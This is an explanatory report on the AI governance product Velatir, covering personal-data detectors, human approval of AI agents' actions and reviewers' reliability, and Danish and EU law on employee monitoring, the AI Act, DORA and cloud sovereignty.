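The two general-purpose language models did best, probably because they can use the meaning of a sentence. Presidio, an open-source tool that Microsoft developed, found only 2 per cent of partial details, such as an initial with a surname or the last four digits of a number, while Claude found 84 per cent. Records in the full set averaged 24 pieces of personal information, many more than an ordinary prompt, so the scores are better for ranking detectors than for predicting how many alerts an office would get. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models, which would probably score higher.

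*Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports a smaller test of OpenAI's filter, on 100 short artificial texts, with 62 per cent precision and 63 per cent recall. Dates caused almost half of the false alarms, and the filter most often missed addresses in languages other than English. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), Presidio flagged mathematical notation as personal details, while language models cut false alarms by up to 90 per cent with similar recall. Finance and engineering departments will probably see more false alarms than others because their prompts contain many dates and numbers.

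Velatir does not say in its guides to the agent whether Data Protection uses patterns, a language model or both. Knowing this would help a buyer judge how well Data Protection is likely to handle health information and partial names.

Some companies accept that detectors make mistakes and combine them with other controls. A payments company describes its own prompt filter in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026). The filter combines fixed patterns with a trained model. Both run inside the company's network, so no outside supplier receives the text before the check. The filter blocks the request, removes the sensitive parts, or replaces them with realistic substitutes and restores the originals in the answer, depending on the use. A false alarm does much less harm with substitutes because the employee can keep working. The company says the filter reduces exposure but cannot guarantee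 that nothing sensitive gets out.

### Approving an AI agent's action

Velatir's older approval function covers AI agents' actions. For example, if an agent has written a newsletter and is about to send it to 1,500 customers, Velatir's software kit or n8n component pauses the sending and creates a review task.

Velatir first assesses the request automatically. According to Velatir's *What Are Review Tasks?*, this usually takes less than 30 seconds. If the risk is low, Velatir approves the request and the newsletter goes out without human review. If the risk is medium or high, the task goes to the reviewers the company has chosen.

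According to Velatir's guide to the n8n component, the reviewer sees the action's name, a description such as "Send marketing email to 1,500 customers", and the data that the workflow passed on. The request can also include the AI's own explanation of the action. That explanation may save time, but it comes from the system under review, so the reviewer still has reason to check the recipient list itself, even if the AI describes it confidently.

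The reviewer can approve the newsletter, reject it or ask for a change. If the reviewer rejects it, the software kit raises an error in the developer's program. A request for a change comes back with the reviewer's comment, and in n8n the developer can send the newsletter back to an editing step and then to a second review.

Velatir gives two accounts of the states a task passes through. The differences affect developers whose own code reacts to a task's state.

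| State | *What Are Review Tasks?* | Velatir's *Task States* (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pending | Waiting for the automatic assessment | Waiting for a person's decision |
| Processing | Automatic assessment under way | A reviewer is working on the task |
| Requires intervention | Waiting for a person's decision | Needs further review |
| Approved | Passed the automatic assessment or a person's review | Has all the approvals it needs |
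| Rejected | A reviewer refused | A reviewer refused |
| Change requested | A reviewer wants changes first | A reviewer wants changes first |

A company can require several approvals for one task. The task then waits for all of them, and a single refusal ends it.

Velatir's documents also differ on what happens when nobody answers. In *Task States* the workflow continues through an error route, while in the guide to the n8n component it stops. The newsletter should stay unsent in both cases, but an error route could still run other steps, such as recording the campaign as finished. The software kit separately limits how many times it checks for an answer. Velatir's example for deleting a user account checks 30 times at two-second intervals, which gives the reviewer one minute.

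Developers can easily make two mistakes when setting up the n8n component. If they connect only the "approved" route, the component discards the data when a reviewer rejects the newsletter or asks for a change. If they put the approval step inside a loop that sends the emails one by one, it can create 1,500 review tasks, so they should ask for approval once, before the loop starts.

n8n has its own approval steps. In Velatir's *Now Available as part of the n8n Ecosystem*, the company argues that developers have to set these up separately in every workflow and for each channel, whereas its component applies the same rules and keeps one log for all of them. That is a reasonable argument for a company with dozens of workflows. A company with one or two can probably manage with n8n's built-in steps.

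### Whether an escalation pauses the work

In Velatir's older design, a person's decision always came before the action. Velatir's *Platform Architecture* describes workflows in which the customer placed a "human intervention" step. When a trace reached that step, Velatir created a review task and the workflow waited. Since Velatir moved to Observers and Enforcers, it is less clear whether any action waits for a person's decision.

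In April 2026 Velatir wrote that an Enforcer could require human approval before a trace proceeded. By then Velatir had removed the pages on review tasks, the software kits and the n8n component from its documentation index, although developers could still download the kits and the component. In May an escalation only sent a notification to the connected channels. Velatir's *What is a Trace?*, from the same month, also mentions notifying the team but not waiting for approval. Under that description, a prompt with sensitive data could reach the AI service before anyone had read the alert.

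Velatir's June description, *What Is an Escalation?*, again includes the pause. The trace is "held for a person to review", typically after a finding that the customer has marked as highly critical. The alert moves from "sent" to "acknowledged" when someone takes it on, and to "resolved" after a decision. The software may have changed between May and June, or the May description may have been incomplete.

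Velatir does not explain there how long it holds a trace, what the employee sees in the meantime or what happens if nobody responds. A newsletter can wait an hour for approval, but someone in the middle of a chatbot conversation will probably give up after a minute or two and may try another tool. For employees' prompts, an immediate block with a clear explanation may work better than a review.

A customer that needs approval before an action should have Velatir confirm in the contract that an escalation stops the trace. The customer can test this by escalating a made-up prompt, leaving the alert unanswered and checking whether the prompt reaches the AI service.

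### How well people review the work of machines

A pause is useful only if the reviewer notices what is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 36 people who had at least basic Python programming skills. Each completed six short tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of them, the code contained an error that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

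Participants left 43 of the 71 hidden errors unresolved. In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed errors when a check failed visibly. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden error, compared with 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the hidden errors and beginners 17 per cent, though those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

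An obvious failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These groups are too small for a reliable estimate of how fast attention fades.

The newsletter could contain the same kind of hidden error. Suppose that 40 of the 1,500 recipients have unsubscribed. The text reads well and the number of recipients looks plausible, so a reviewer who sees the summary in Slack will probably approve it. A program can reliably find the error in a second by comparing the recipients with the unsubscribe list, so the developer should build in that check and leave the reviewer to judge the content and timing.

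Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested annotations. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. Rejecting a Velatir review task should therefore take no more effort than approving it. A company that requires a written reason only for rejections gives its reviewers an incentive to approve.

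But the evidence for automation bias is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. In all four studies that did not find the bias, experts did work from their own field, and the other studies with such experts found a much weaker effect. A marketing manager may therefore review a newsletter more carefully than the experiments with online workers suggest, especially if the manager will have to handle customers' complaints.

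Better displays may not make reviewers more accurate. In user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a long record of an AI agent's steps missed small but consequential errors. The researchers then designed a screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not noticeably more accurate. Reviewers may therefore like a new dashboard without making better decisions.

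### Sending only risky cases to reviewers

People who have to approve one request after another stop reading them closely, a problem that *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls "approval fatigue". The usual answer is to send reviewers only the risky cases. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that reviewing every action leads to "rubber-stamp approvals". AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three levels of oversight, based on how much harm an action could do and whether anyone can undo it. Agents carry out the safest actions alone, notify someone about others and wait for approval of the most serious.

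In the newsletter example, the AI agent could write drafts alone and notify the team when it saves one to a shared folder. Sending the newsletter would need approval because nobody can take back 1,500 emails. Velatir's system similarly lets low-risk requests pass automatically. The company says its agents send people only the cases that need human judgement.

The principle is sensible, but it relies on the automatic assessment to recognise risk. In the worked example, each day the agent would miss ten sensitive prompts, which no reviewer would see, and send 198 harmless prompts for review alongside 90 sensitive ones. Cloudflare, which sells data loss prevention software, acknowledges the same difficulty with simple pattern rules in *Improving Data Loss Prevention accuracy with AI-powered context analysis*. False alarms tire reviewers, and customers may stop relying on the product.

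For actions with serious consequences, a fixed rule is safer than a risk score. For example, the company can require a person to approve every email to more than 100 customers, whatever its risk score. The rule is easy to check, and it applies even when the text of a large mailing seems harmless.

Velatir's reports on approval rates and response times can help a company tell whether its reviewers are still paying attention. If they approve nearly everything within a few seconds, they are probably not reading the requests. To check, the company can occasionally add an invented request with a known error, such as a newsletter addressed to the wrong customer group, and count how many reviewers catch it. The company needs to make sure that approving the test request doesn't send anything.

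## Meeting the legal duties that come with monitoring staff

Suppose a Danish company wants to use Velatir for all 200 of its office workers. The prompts Velatir captures contain information about the employees who typed them, and often about customers, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, applies. The company is the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data and answers to the regulator for it. Velatir is the "processor", which handles the data on the company's instructions. Buying the software does not transfer the company's duties to Velatir.

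Danish employers have a particular reason to prepare carefully because monitoring through new technologies is one of two main areas of supervision in 2026 for Datatilsynet, the Danish data protection authority, according to GRIP's *Danish DPA releases new supervisory priorities 2026*. The law firm NJORD's *The Danish Data Protection Agency Steps Up Supervision of Employee Monitoring* reports plans for targeted inspections of employers and lists AI-based tools among the technologies affected. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

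### Finding a legal basis

The company first needs a legal basis, which is a ground on which the law permits the use of personal data. Datatilsynet's *Kontrol af medarbejdere* (2023) gives two possible bases for private employers to log internet use. If a collective agreement regulates the monitoring, the basis is section 12(1) of the Danish Data Protection Act. Otherwise it is "legitimate interests" under Article 6 of the GDPR, and the employer has to weigh its reasons against the interests of its staff.

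Keeping customer data out of unapproved chatbots is a good reason to monitor staff, since the GDPR requires the company to protect that data. The company will find it harder to show that it needs to examine every prompt. If staff use only a few AI services, approving two of them and blocking the rest might be enough. The company could then run only Gatekeeper, which checks which service staff use, not what they type, but it should ask Velatir whether the extension would still send the text.

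Prompts can also contain health details, religious beliefs or trade union membership. The GDPR protects such data more strictly, and legitimate interests alone do not justify using it. According to activeMind.legal's *Data protection for employees under Danish law*, Section 12(1) permits its use when necessary to meet employment duties or exercise employment rights under a law or collective agreement. A company without a collective agreement should take legal advice before it monitors departments that handle a lot of this data, such as human resources.

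Asking employees to consent is a poor alternative. Danish law lets employers rely on consent, but activeMind.legal notes that this is controversial because European regulators think employees can almost never refuse freely. Employees can also withdraw their consent, and the company would then have to stop monitoring them.

### Telling staff before monitoring starts

According to Datatilsynet, employers must tell employees clearly and in advance that they log internet use and may examine the log if they suspect a breach of workplace rules. The GDPR also requires employers to explain the purpose of the monitoring, who receives the data, how long they keep it and what rights employees have. TEKNIQ, a Danish employers' organisation, says a line in the employment contract that points to the intranet is not enough. A good notice about Velatir would list the AI services it monitors and explain whether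 the employer saves prompts, who reads the alerts and what happens after a block.

Datatilsynet's guidance describes an employer that keeps a log and examines it when misuse is suspected. Velatir's agents go further by assessing every prompt as the employee submits it. An employer using Velatir therefore can't treat the guidance as approval, and its notice to staff should mention the automatic assessment.

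Many Danish employers must also follow DA and LO's *Aftale om kontrolforanstaltninger* (2006), an agreement on control measures between the main employers' confederation and what was then the largest trade union confederation. Under the agreement, a control measure must have an operational reason, and the means must be reasonable for the purpose. Measures must not be degrading or cause employees loss or significant inconvenience. Individual employees cannot consent to a control measure, when they are hired or later. The agreement does not apply where a collective agreement has its own rules on the subject.

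Under this agreement, the employer must tell staff about a new measure at least six weeks before it begins. If the measure starts on 1 March, staff must know by 18 January. The two-week trial that Velatir recommends already monitors the people who take part, so the six weeks' notice should come before the trial starts. An employer may give shorter notice if advance warning would defeat the measure's purpose or for compelling operational reasons, but a planned software purchase will rarely qualify.

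The agreement also bans measures in home workplaces that violate privacy, and KL and Forhandlingsfællesskabet's *Aftale om kontrolforanstaltninger* (2024) contains the same rule for Danish municipalities. Velatir's software runs on the employee's laptop, so it also works when they are at home. The company should at least explain this to staff and tell them which device or browser they can use for private questions.

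Employers may later want to use the records for something else. Datatilsynet gives the example of an employer that installed an alarm to prevent burglaries and then wants to use the alarm log to check when an employee arrives at work. The employer must first inform the employee and ensure that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Velatir's timestamps raise the same problem, because they could show when someone working from home sent their first prompt of the day.

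### Stronger staff rights in Norway and Germany

In Norway, the rules on control measures are in the Working Environment Act, so they also protect employees without a collective agreement. *Veileder om kontroll og overvåking i arbeidslivet*, a guide from the Norwegian regulators Arbeidstilsynet, Datatilsynet (not the Danish authority of the same name) and Petroleumstilsynet, sets out four phases in which the employer assesses the need and the risks, decides and prepares, introduces the measure, and then evaluates it. A Danish company could usefully adopt the last phase, since a measure that was proportionate in the first year may no longer be necessary once staff have moved to approved tools.

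German employees have more power than Danish employees to stop a measure. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives works councils, which employees elect, a right of co-determination over technical equipment for monitoring behaviour or performance. German labour courts apply this to equipment capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A company with a works council therefore needs the council's agreement, or a decision by a conciliation board, before it switches Velatir on. Under the Danish agreement between DA and LO, employees who object can go to arbitration or the labour court, but the employer does not need their approval first. A company with offices in both countries should start with the German negotiations, which will probably take longest and may change the settings it wants to use elsewhere.

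### The impact assessment and the supplier contract

The GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for the people concerned. Under 2017 guidelines from European data protection authorities, a company that systematically monitors its employees' computers and internet activity is likely to need one. The company must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how it will reduce them. Velatir's documentation helps with the description, but it leaves out details such as whether redaction happens before text leaves the browser and which requests the desktop client decrypts. The company needs these answers from Velatir before it can finish the assessment.

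The company also needs a written data processing agreement with Velatir. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, the agreement must require Velatir to process personal data only on the company's instructions, keep it confidential and secure it suitably. It must also give the company control over sub-processors, the other companies that handle personal data on Velatir's behalf, and cover help with employees' requests about their data, audits, and deletion or return of the data when the contract ends. The index of Velatir's documentation from April 2026 lists no page on such an agreement, on sub-processors or on impact assessments. Velatir may well supply these documents on request, and the company should have them before the trial begins.

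### What Velatir stores

By default, Velatir does not store the text of prompts and responses. It always keeps a basic record of each trace, and a customer that wants more has to turn on the "Save session data" setting.

| Always kept | Kept only if the customer chooses to |
|---|---|
| The AI service and whether the trace was sent or received | The text of prompts and responses |
| The agents' assessments and the outcome | The inputs to functions in connected software |
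| The time and the workspace | Detailed metadata |

This default helps protect privacy because nobody can later steal or misread text that Velatir never stored. But the agents still have to read each prompt to assess it, so staff are still monitored. The basic record can also be sensitive. If it shows that Data Protection found health information in a prompt at 22:40, and the company can link the record to one person, it reveals something about that person even without the text.

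It isn't clear how easily the company could make that link. The employee's name is not on Velatir's list of the data it always keeps, but an optional directory helper can add a department and an office to every trace. The company can check by sending one prompt with the default settings and looking at the record it creates.

If the customer saves the text, Velatir encrypts it with the customer's key. The customer keeps the private key needed to read it, and Velatir says it cannot read the stored text. Velatir's server still needs the text in readable form during the assessment, so the encryption protects it only afterwards. The customer also has to guard the private key and keep a backup, since losing the key would presumably make the saved text permanently unreadable.

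Velatir says its support staff can access an account only if the customer allows it, and that the customer can withdraw that access immediately. At the customer company, anyone with even the lowest workspace role, "Reader", can view traces. Velatir suggests the highest role for people who oversee their team's workspace, so a line manager could see the AI use of people whose pay and promotion they decide.

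### Limits on how long the company keeps data

The GDPR allows a company to keep personal data only as long as it needs the data for its purpose. Customers choose how long to keep saved text in Velatir, and the software then deletes it automatically. Velatir does not describe a similar setting for the basic record or say how long that record is kept. A customer still has to set a limit for any records it can link to a person, so it should agree on one with Velatir in the contract.

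The audit log raises a similar problem. It records who changed a setting, who joined or left the account, who logged in, and which reviewer approved or rejected a request. Velatir says nobody can edit or delete these entries. That makes the log better evidence, because an administrator cannot change a setting to read employees' prompts and then delete the record of the change. But the log also names administrators and reviewers, who have the same data protection rights as everyone else. Keeping entries is easy to justify only while they are useful, so the contract should give a date when Velatir deletes old ones.

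Employees can also ask for a copy of the data their employer holds about them. Velatir can export this data, but someone at the employer still has to remove other people's information before handing it over.

### Storing little and proving much

Velatir promises that its audit trail is always complete and includes "the original trace", but with the default settings the trail cannot contain the complete text. LangWatch, whose software monitors AI applications, is more open about the choice to drop text in its own product. Text dropped on arrival cannot leak later, but nobody can recover it for an investigation.

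Suppose a salesperson pastes a customer list into an unapproved chatbot, Velatir's Data Protection agent wrongly allows it, and the company finds out months later. Velatir's basic record includes the chatbot, the time, the workspace and the agent's decision to allow the prompt, but not the number of people on the list. If this is a personal data breach that puts people at risk, the company generally has 72 hours after discovering it to notify the regulator, and the notification should give the approximate number of people affected where possible. To estimate that number, the company would have to reconstruct the list from other systems or ask the salesperson.

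The missing text can also hurt employees. If a manager accuses someone of leaking customer data and the employee replies that the names were invented for a training exercise, the basic record can't show who is right. Managers should not discipline anyone based on an agent's verdict alone, especially since many of those verdicts may be false alarms.

Reviewers face the problem sooner, because they must read a prompt to decide whether it may go ahead. Velatir does not explain what a reviewer sees when the company has chosen not to save text. If the alert in Slack or Teams includes the prompt, a copy will stay there after Velatir has deleted its own. To check, the company can escalate an invented prompt with the default settings and look at both the alert and the stored record.

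Saving everything would solve these problems but create an archive of nearly everything staff have asked an AI system. Velatir describes the setting as organisation-wide, so a company apparently can't save text only for finance staff or only for prompts that an agent has flagged. For most employers, the default is the better choice. A company that needs the text for a specific purpose could save it for about 30 days, which is long enough to investigate most alerts that someone reads promptly.

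An AI agent's actions are easier to document. For the newsletter to 1,500 customers, Velatir's log can record who approved the mailing and when, while the mailing system keeps the recipient list. If both records include the same reference number, an auditor can match them without Velatir storing the list.

### The objection that this is surveillance

Employees have good reason to object to this kind of monitoring. People ask chatbots about symptoms, arguments with their manager or how to word a job application, and few would send the same text to their employer. Velatir's software checks everyone's prompts, not just those of employees under suspicion. The Danish law firm Horten cites surveys in which more employees feel watched because of new digital tools, which can lead to distrust and lower well-being. Staff who distrust the software may also switch to their own phones.

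Supporters can reply that the company is responsible for its customers' data and that customers cannot protect themselves if an employee carelessly pastes that data into an AI tool. Banning AI would restrict staff more than checking their prompts, and many employees would probably ignore the ban. Horten adds that employees often view digital change more favourably when management explains what data it collects. The company can explain this in the required notice.

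In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had read an engineer's private chat messages on a work account and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect his privacy, partly because its courts had not established whether he knew in advance how far the monitoring went. It told national courts to distinguish between monitoring the flow of messages and reading their content, and to ask whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

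By that standard, Velatir's default is easier to defend than an archive of prompts, because people at the company mostly see the flow of data rather than the prompts themselves. It is still more intrusive than a list of approved services, because software examines the content. Monitoring is therefore reasonable where staff handle patient records or customers' financial data, but much harder to justify in a department that has little confidential information.

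The company can also make its promises easier to check. It can give access to two or three people in security or compliance and to no line managers. It can agree with staff representatives to keep "Save session data" off and let one of them inspect the log of settings changes every few months. Employees who are still worried can complain to Datatilsynet, as the Danish engineers' union IDA explains in *Monitoring at work*.

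### What the AI Act requires of a company that uses AI

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that uses an AI system in its work is a "deployer", and one that develops a system and puts it on the market is a "provider". Providers have most of the technical duties. As of December 2026, deployers' main general duty is to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks.

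This duty has applied since 2 February 2025, but lawmakers have weakened it. Originally, companies had to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must "take measures to support the development" of AI literacy but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The new wording took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Some official pages are out of date, including a European Commission page that still gives the old wording.

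The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur says in its guidance *AI literacy* that companies don't need certificates, standard courses or an AI officer. It recommends that they find out who uses which AI systems and for what, design training to match, and record its content and participants. Velatir's usage data can help with the first step, although it will show which services people use more reliably than what they use them for.

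The stricter duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

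European Commission's *Article 26* contains the deployer's duties for high-risk systems. The table compares the main ones with what Velatir can contribute.

| Duty | What Velatir can contribute | What the employer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Assign human oversight | Send actions to a reviewer and record the decision | Choose competent people and give them training, authority and support |
| Keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months | Keep its own traces, which are a different record | Get the logs from the high-risk system and store them |
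| Monitor the system and report serious incidents | Flag some unusual inputs or outputs | Judge the incident, inform the supplier and authorities, and stop using the system if necessary |
| Tell workers and their representatives before using it at work | Nothing in its documentation | Write and deliver the notice |
| Tell people when the system helps make decisions about them | Nothing in its documentation | Inform applicants, customers or others affected |

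Velatir's approval record would help an inspector but wouldn't be sufficient evidence of human oversight. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, such evidence includes the reviewer's name and authority to decide, what triggers an intervention and where problems are escalated. Velatir can record the reviewer's name and decision, but it can't show that the reviewer understood the case. The experiments on hidden errors suggest that many approvals would look fine in a log even though the reviewer had missed the problem.

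### Deciding whether a use is high-risk

The company also has to decide which of its AI uses are high-risk. Velatir's catalogue cannot settle this, because the same chatbot can be harmless in one department and high-risk in another. If a recruiter pastes in 40 CVs and asks for a ranking, the basic record shows only that someone in human resources used the chatbot. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, tools that materially influence who gets a job will generally be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice. An employer that turns a general chatbot into a recruitment system could become its provider under the AI Act, with far heavier duties. It can reduce this risk by banning such uses in its AI policy and writing a custom instruction for Data Protection to block requests to rank applicants.

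Velatir could also be a high-risk system under the AI Act. The Act's high-risk list includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, and the Commission interprets the employment category broadly, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. There is a good argument that an agent that looks for card numbers falls outside the list, because it checks text rather than evaluating the person who wrote it. A monthly ranking of employees by blocked prompts, or a score for how well each person uses AI, would be much closer to evaluating workers. The Act's exemptions for minor tasks exclude profiling, so they would not cover such a score if it amounted to profiling.

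IDPC's *Draft European Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) described the guidelines in May, when they were still a draft. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company. Until then, the employer should ask Velatir for a written statement of how it classifies its tools and avoid reports that score individual employees.

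### Additional duties for financial firms

Banks, insurers and most other financial firms must also comply with DORA, the EU regulation on digital resilience, which has applied since 17 January 2025. Under DORA, a bank remains fully responsible for risks from its technology suppliers. It must assess Velatir before signing, enter the contract in a register that its supervisor can request, and include terms on data locations, security, service levels, termination and help with incidents.

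The requirements are stricter if the software supports a "critical or important" function, meaning one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. The bank then needs broader audit rights and a tested plan for leaving the supplier. A browser extension that only observes marketing staff probably wouldn't support such a function, but an approval step that every large payment must pass through might, since payments could stop if Velatir's service failed. The bank should therefore classify each use separately.

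DORA also sets short deadlines for reporting serious technology incidents. A bank must send its first report within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. A promise from Velatir to report problems "without undue delay" would be too vague, so the bank should ask for a fixed number of hours and a contact who answers at night.

Velatir can help a bank find AI services that its staff use without the bank having a contract with the provider, so the bank can block them or sign a proper agreement. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, financial firms meet the duty to monitor high-risk systems by following the governance rules in financial services law, and they keep the systems' logs with the documents those rules already require.

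## Checking the claim of European ownership

Velatir claims that its platform runs entirely on infrastructure that European companies own and host, and uses none of the US hyperscalers (very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google). Christian Møller, its chief operating officer, said that "sovereign cloud" often means "American platforms with a European label". Tech.eu and The Next Web repeat the claim about Velatir's infrastructure, but neither names the hosting company, so their readers cannot check who owns it.

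On its own website, Velatir promises that its infrastructure is in the EU, but not that it is European-owned. In its data privacy documentation, the company writes that the platform runs on "EU-based infrastructure" and that customers' data stays within the EU. Its home page has the phrase "Built on EU infrastructure". An Amazon data centre in Frankfurt would fit both descriptions. A German company, A100 ROW GmbH, provides the infrastructure there, according to AWS's list of sub-processors, but Amazon owns that company.

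The weaker wording dates from spring 2026 and the stronger claim from August. Velatir may have used European-owned hosts all along and described them loosely. But it had earlier access to Microsoft's Azure cloud, so a buyer can reasonably ask whether customer data was ever there. "European-owned" is also broader than "EU-owned", since a British or Swiss host would qualify. A customer paying for European ownership should get the stronger wording and the host's name into the contract.

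### Four meanings of "sovereign"

People use "sovereign" for at least four things: where a provider stores data, who owns the provider, whose law can force it to disclose the data, and who can cut the service off. A service can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Storing data in the EU is the easiest thing to promise, and all the hyperscalers offer it. It matters for the GDPR, which restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU, but it doesn't show who controls the servers.

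Ownership determines who can give orders to the provider's managers, and it can change after a customer has signed. In November 2025 the American company Kyndryl announced plans to buy Solvinity, a Dutch firm that runs infrastructure for DigiD, the login system for Dutch public services. The servers would have stayed where they were. Velatir is Danish and the funds it names as investors are Nordic, but an American buyer could also make an offer for Velatir or its host. The contract should require the provider to give notice of a change of owner and let the customer leave if one happens.

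A country's legal power over a provider depends on where the provider does business as well as on who owns it. An Ontario court ordered OVHcloud, a French cloud company that also operates in Canada, to hand over data stored on servers in Europe to Canadian police, according to *Data Localization and the Sovereign Cloud* (2026), a guide to EU cloud rules from the law firm Orrick.

Being cut off from a service is a separate risk because it can hurt a customer even if nobody has accessed its data. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court as a whole. Such sanctions are very unlikely for most Danish companies, but a company that routes every large payment through an approval step should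 know who could disable that step.

### How the CLOUD Act reaches data in Europe

The American law behind most of these worries is the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act, or CLOUD Act, of 2018. It amended an older law on stored electronic communications to require providers of communication or remote computing services to disclose data "within such provider's possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Because the test is control, a US court can probably order an American parent company to retrieve data from its German subsidiary's servers if the parent is able to.

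Congress passed the act in March 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering this problem. In 2013 US investigators in a drug case had obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft kept in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the old law did not cover data stored abroad. The new act settled the question. The government got a new warrant under it, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case in April 2018 because there was nothing left to decide.

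In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, a senior lawyer at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He said under oath that he could not, but added that it had never happened. VEXXHOST, which sells private clouds and so benefits from such doubts, cites the hearing as a reason for customers to check where their data goes rather than rely on the region they selected.

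Under the act, US investigators generally need a warrant to obtain the content of messages on European servers, and a judge must first find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The act applies to stored data. Velatir's default settings save no prompts, and a customer that chooses to save them holds the decryption key itself. An order could still cover the basic record of which AI services people used and what the agents found.

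European ownership also doesn't put data beyond American law. A European hosting company with data centres or many customers in the United States may fall under US jurisdiction, much as OVHcloud fell under Canada's. The EU has a similar law, the e-Evidence Regulation. Since 18 August 2026, it has allowed prosecutors in one participating EU country to order a service provider in another to produce data, wherever it is stored. A customer that picks a purely European supplier is mainly choosing which courts can order disclosure and what rights it has to object.

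### The buyer's checks, in order

**The hosting company** comes first because everything else runs on its servers. Velatir's technical documentation does not name one, and the index that Velatir published in April 2026 has no page on hosting. The browser extension sends prompts to api.velatir.com by default, according to Velatir's setup guide. A network administrator can get a first indication of the host in a few minutes by looking up that server's IP address in public registers, which list the company whose network it belongs to. If Velatir uses a protective service in front of its server, the registers may show the company that runs that service instead. The buyer then has another company to ask about, since such services often decrypt the traffic that passes through them.

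The buyer should then ask for the host's full legal name and look up its parent company. A name ending in GmbH or ApS is little evidence of European ownership, because an American company can own a European subsidiary, as Amazon does with its Frankfurt operator. Velatir's Firefox listing mentions that customers can host the server themselves. Those who do can choose who owns the infrastructure, but they should check which outside services their copy still contacts.

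Velatir's documentation contains no list of sub-processors. The privacy policy linked from the Chrome and Firefox listings is worth reading, but such policies often give only categories of recipients. The buyer needs a list with each sub-processor's legal name, country, ultimate owner and task. AWS's list is a useful model, although AWS is the kind of supplier that Velatir rejects. It gives each company's name, location and task, and AWS promises at least 30 days' notice before adding a new one.

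The EU's Data Act gives the buyer some leverage. Orrick notes that it covers software sold as an online service as well as raw computing power, and that providers must guard non-personal data in the EU against unlawful access by foreign governments. Article 28 also requires providers to state on their websites which jurisdiction their infrastructure falls under. The act probably covers Velatir's service, so the company should be able to point to that statement.

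The AI model that evaluates prompts may matter more than the host. Velatir's server runs agents that assess every prompt, and an older home page of Velatir's documentation calls the evaluation "AI-powered". Neither that page nor Velatir's description of its agents names the model or says where it runs. If the agents sent prompts to an American company's model, that company would receive every prompt, including those Velatir then blocked, such as one containing a customer list that never reached ChatGPT.

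A small company would be tempted to build its agents this way, because running a capable model for thousands of prompts a day takes expensive hardware. DLA Piper's *Why your AI is only as sovereign as your cloud* (2025) argues that only the cloud offers computing power on the scale AI models need. Velatir could instead buy access to a model from a European company or run a freely downloadable one on its European servers. A downloaded model does not send text back to its maker, so its origin hardly matters for confidentiality. The buyer should ask which model Velatir uses, who runs it, in which country, and whether Velatir ever switches to another model when the first is busy.

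Velatir promises in its Firefox listing that the extension sends data only to the customer's Velatir server and "never to third parties". The promise doesn't cover what the server does with the text afterwards.

**Email and messaging** can undo much of the benefit of European ownership. When a prompt needs a person's decision, Velatir can notify the reviewer in Slack or Microsoft Teams, both owned by American companies. According to Velatir's *Slack Approval Workflows*, the message includes "full request data and metadata", and its *Teams Approval System* describes cards with the full context of the trace. Reviewers receive the prompts that looked most dangerous, so a company could keep a patient's diagnosis from reaching a chatbot but still copy it to Slack.

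Both pages were missing from the April index, so the current product may send less. If a test escalation shows that the message includes the prompt, reviewers can work in Velatir's web dashboard instead. Velatir also sends notices by email, and its documentation doesn't name the company that delivers them. That company would learn very little from a notice that contains only a link to the dashboard.

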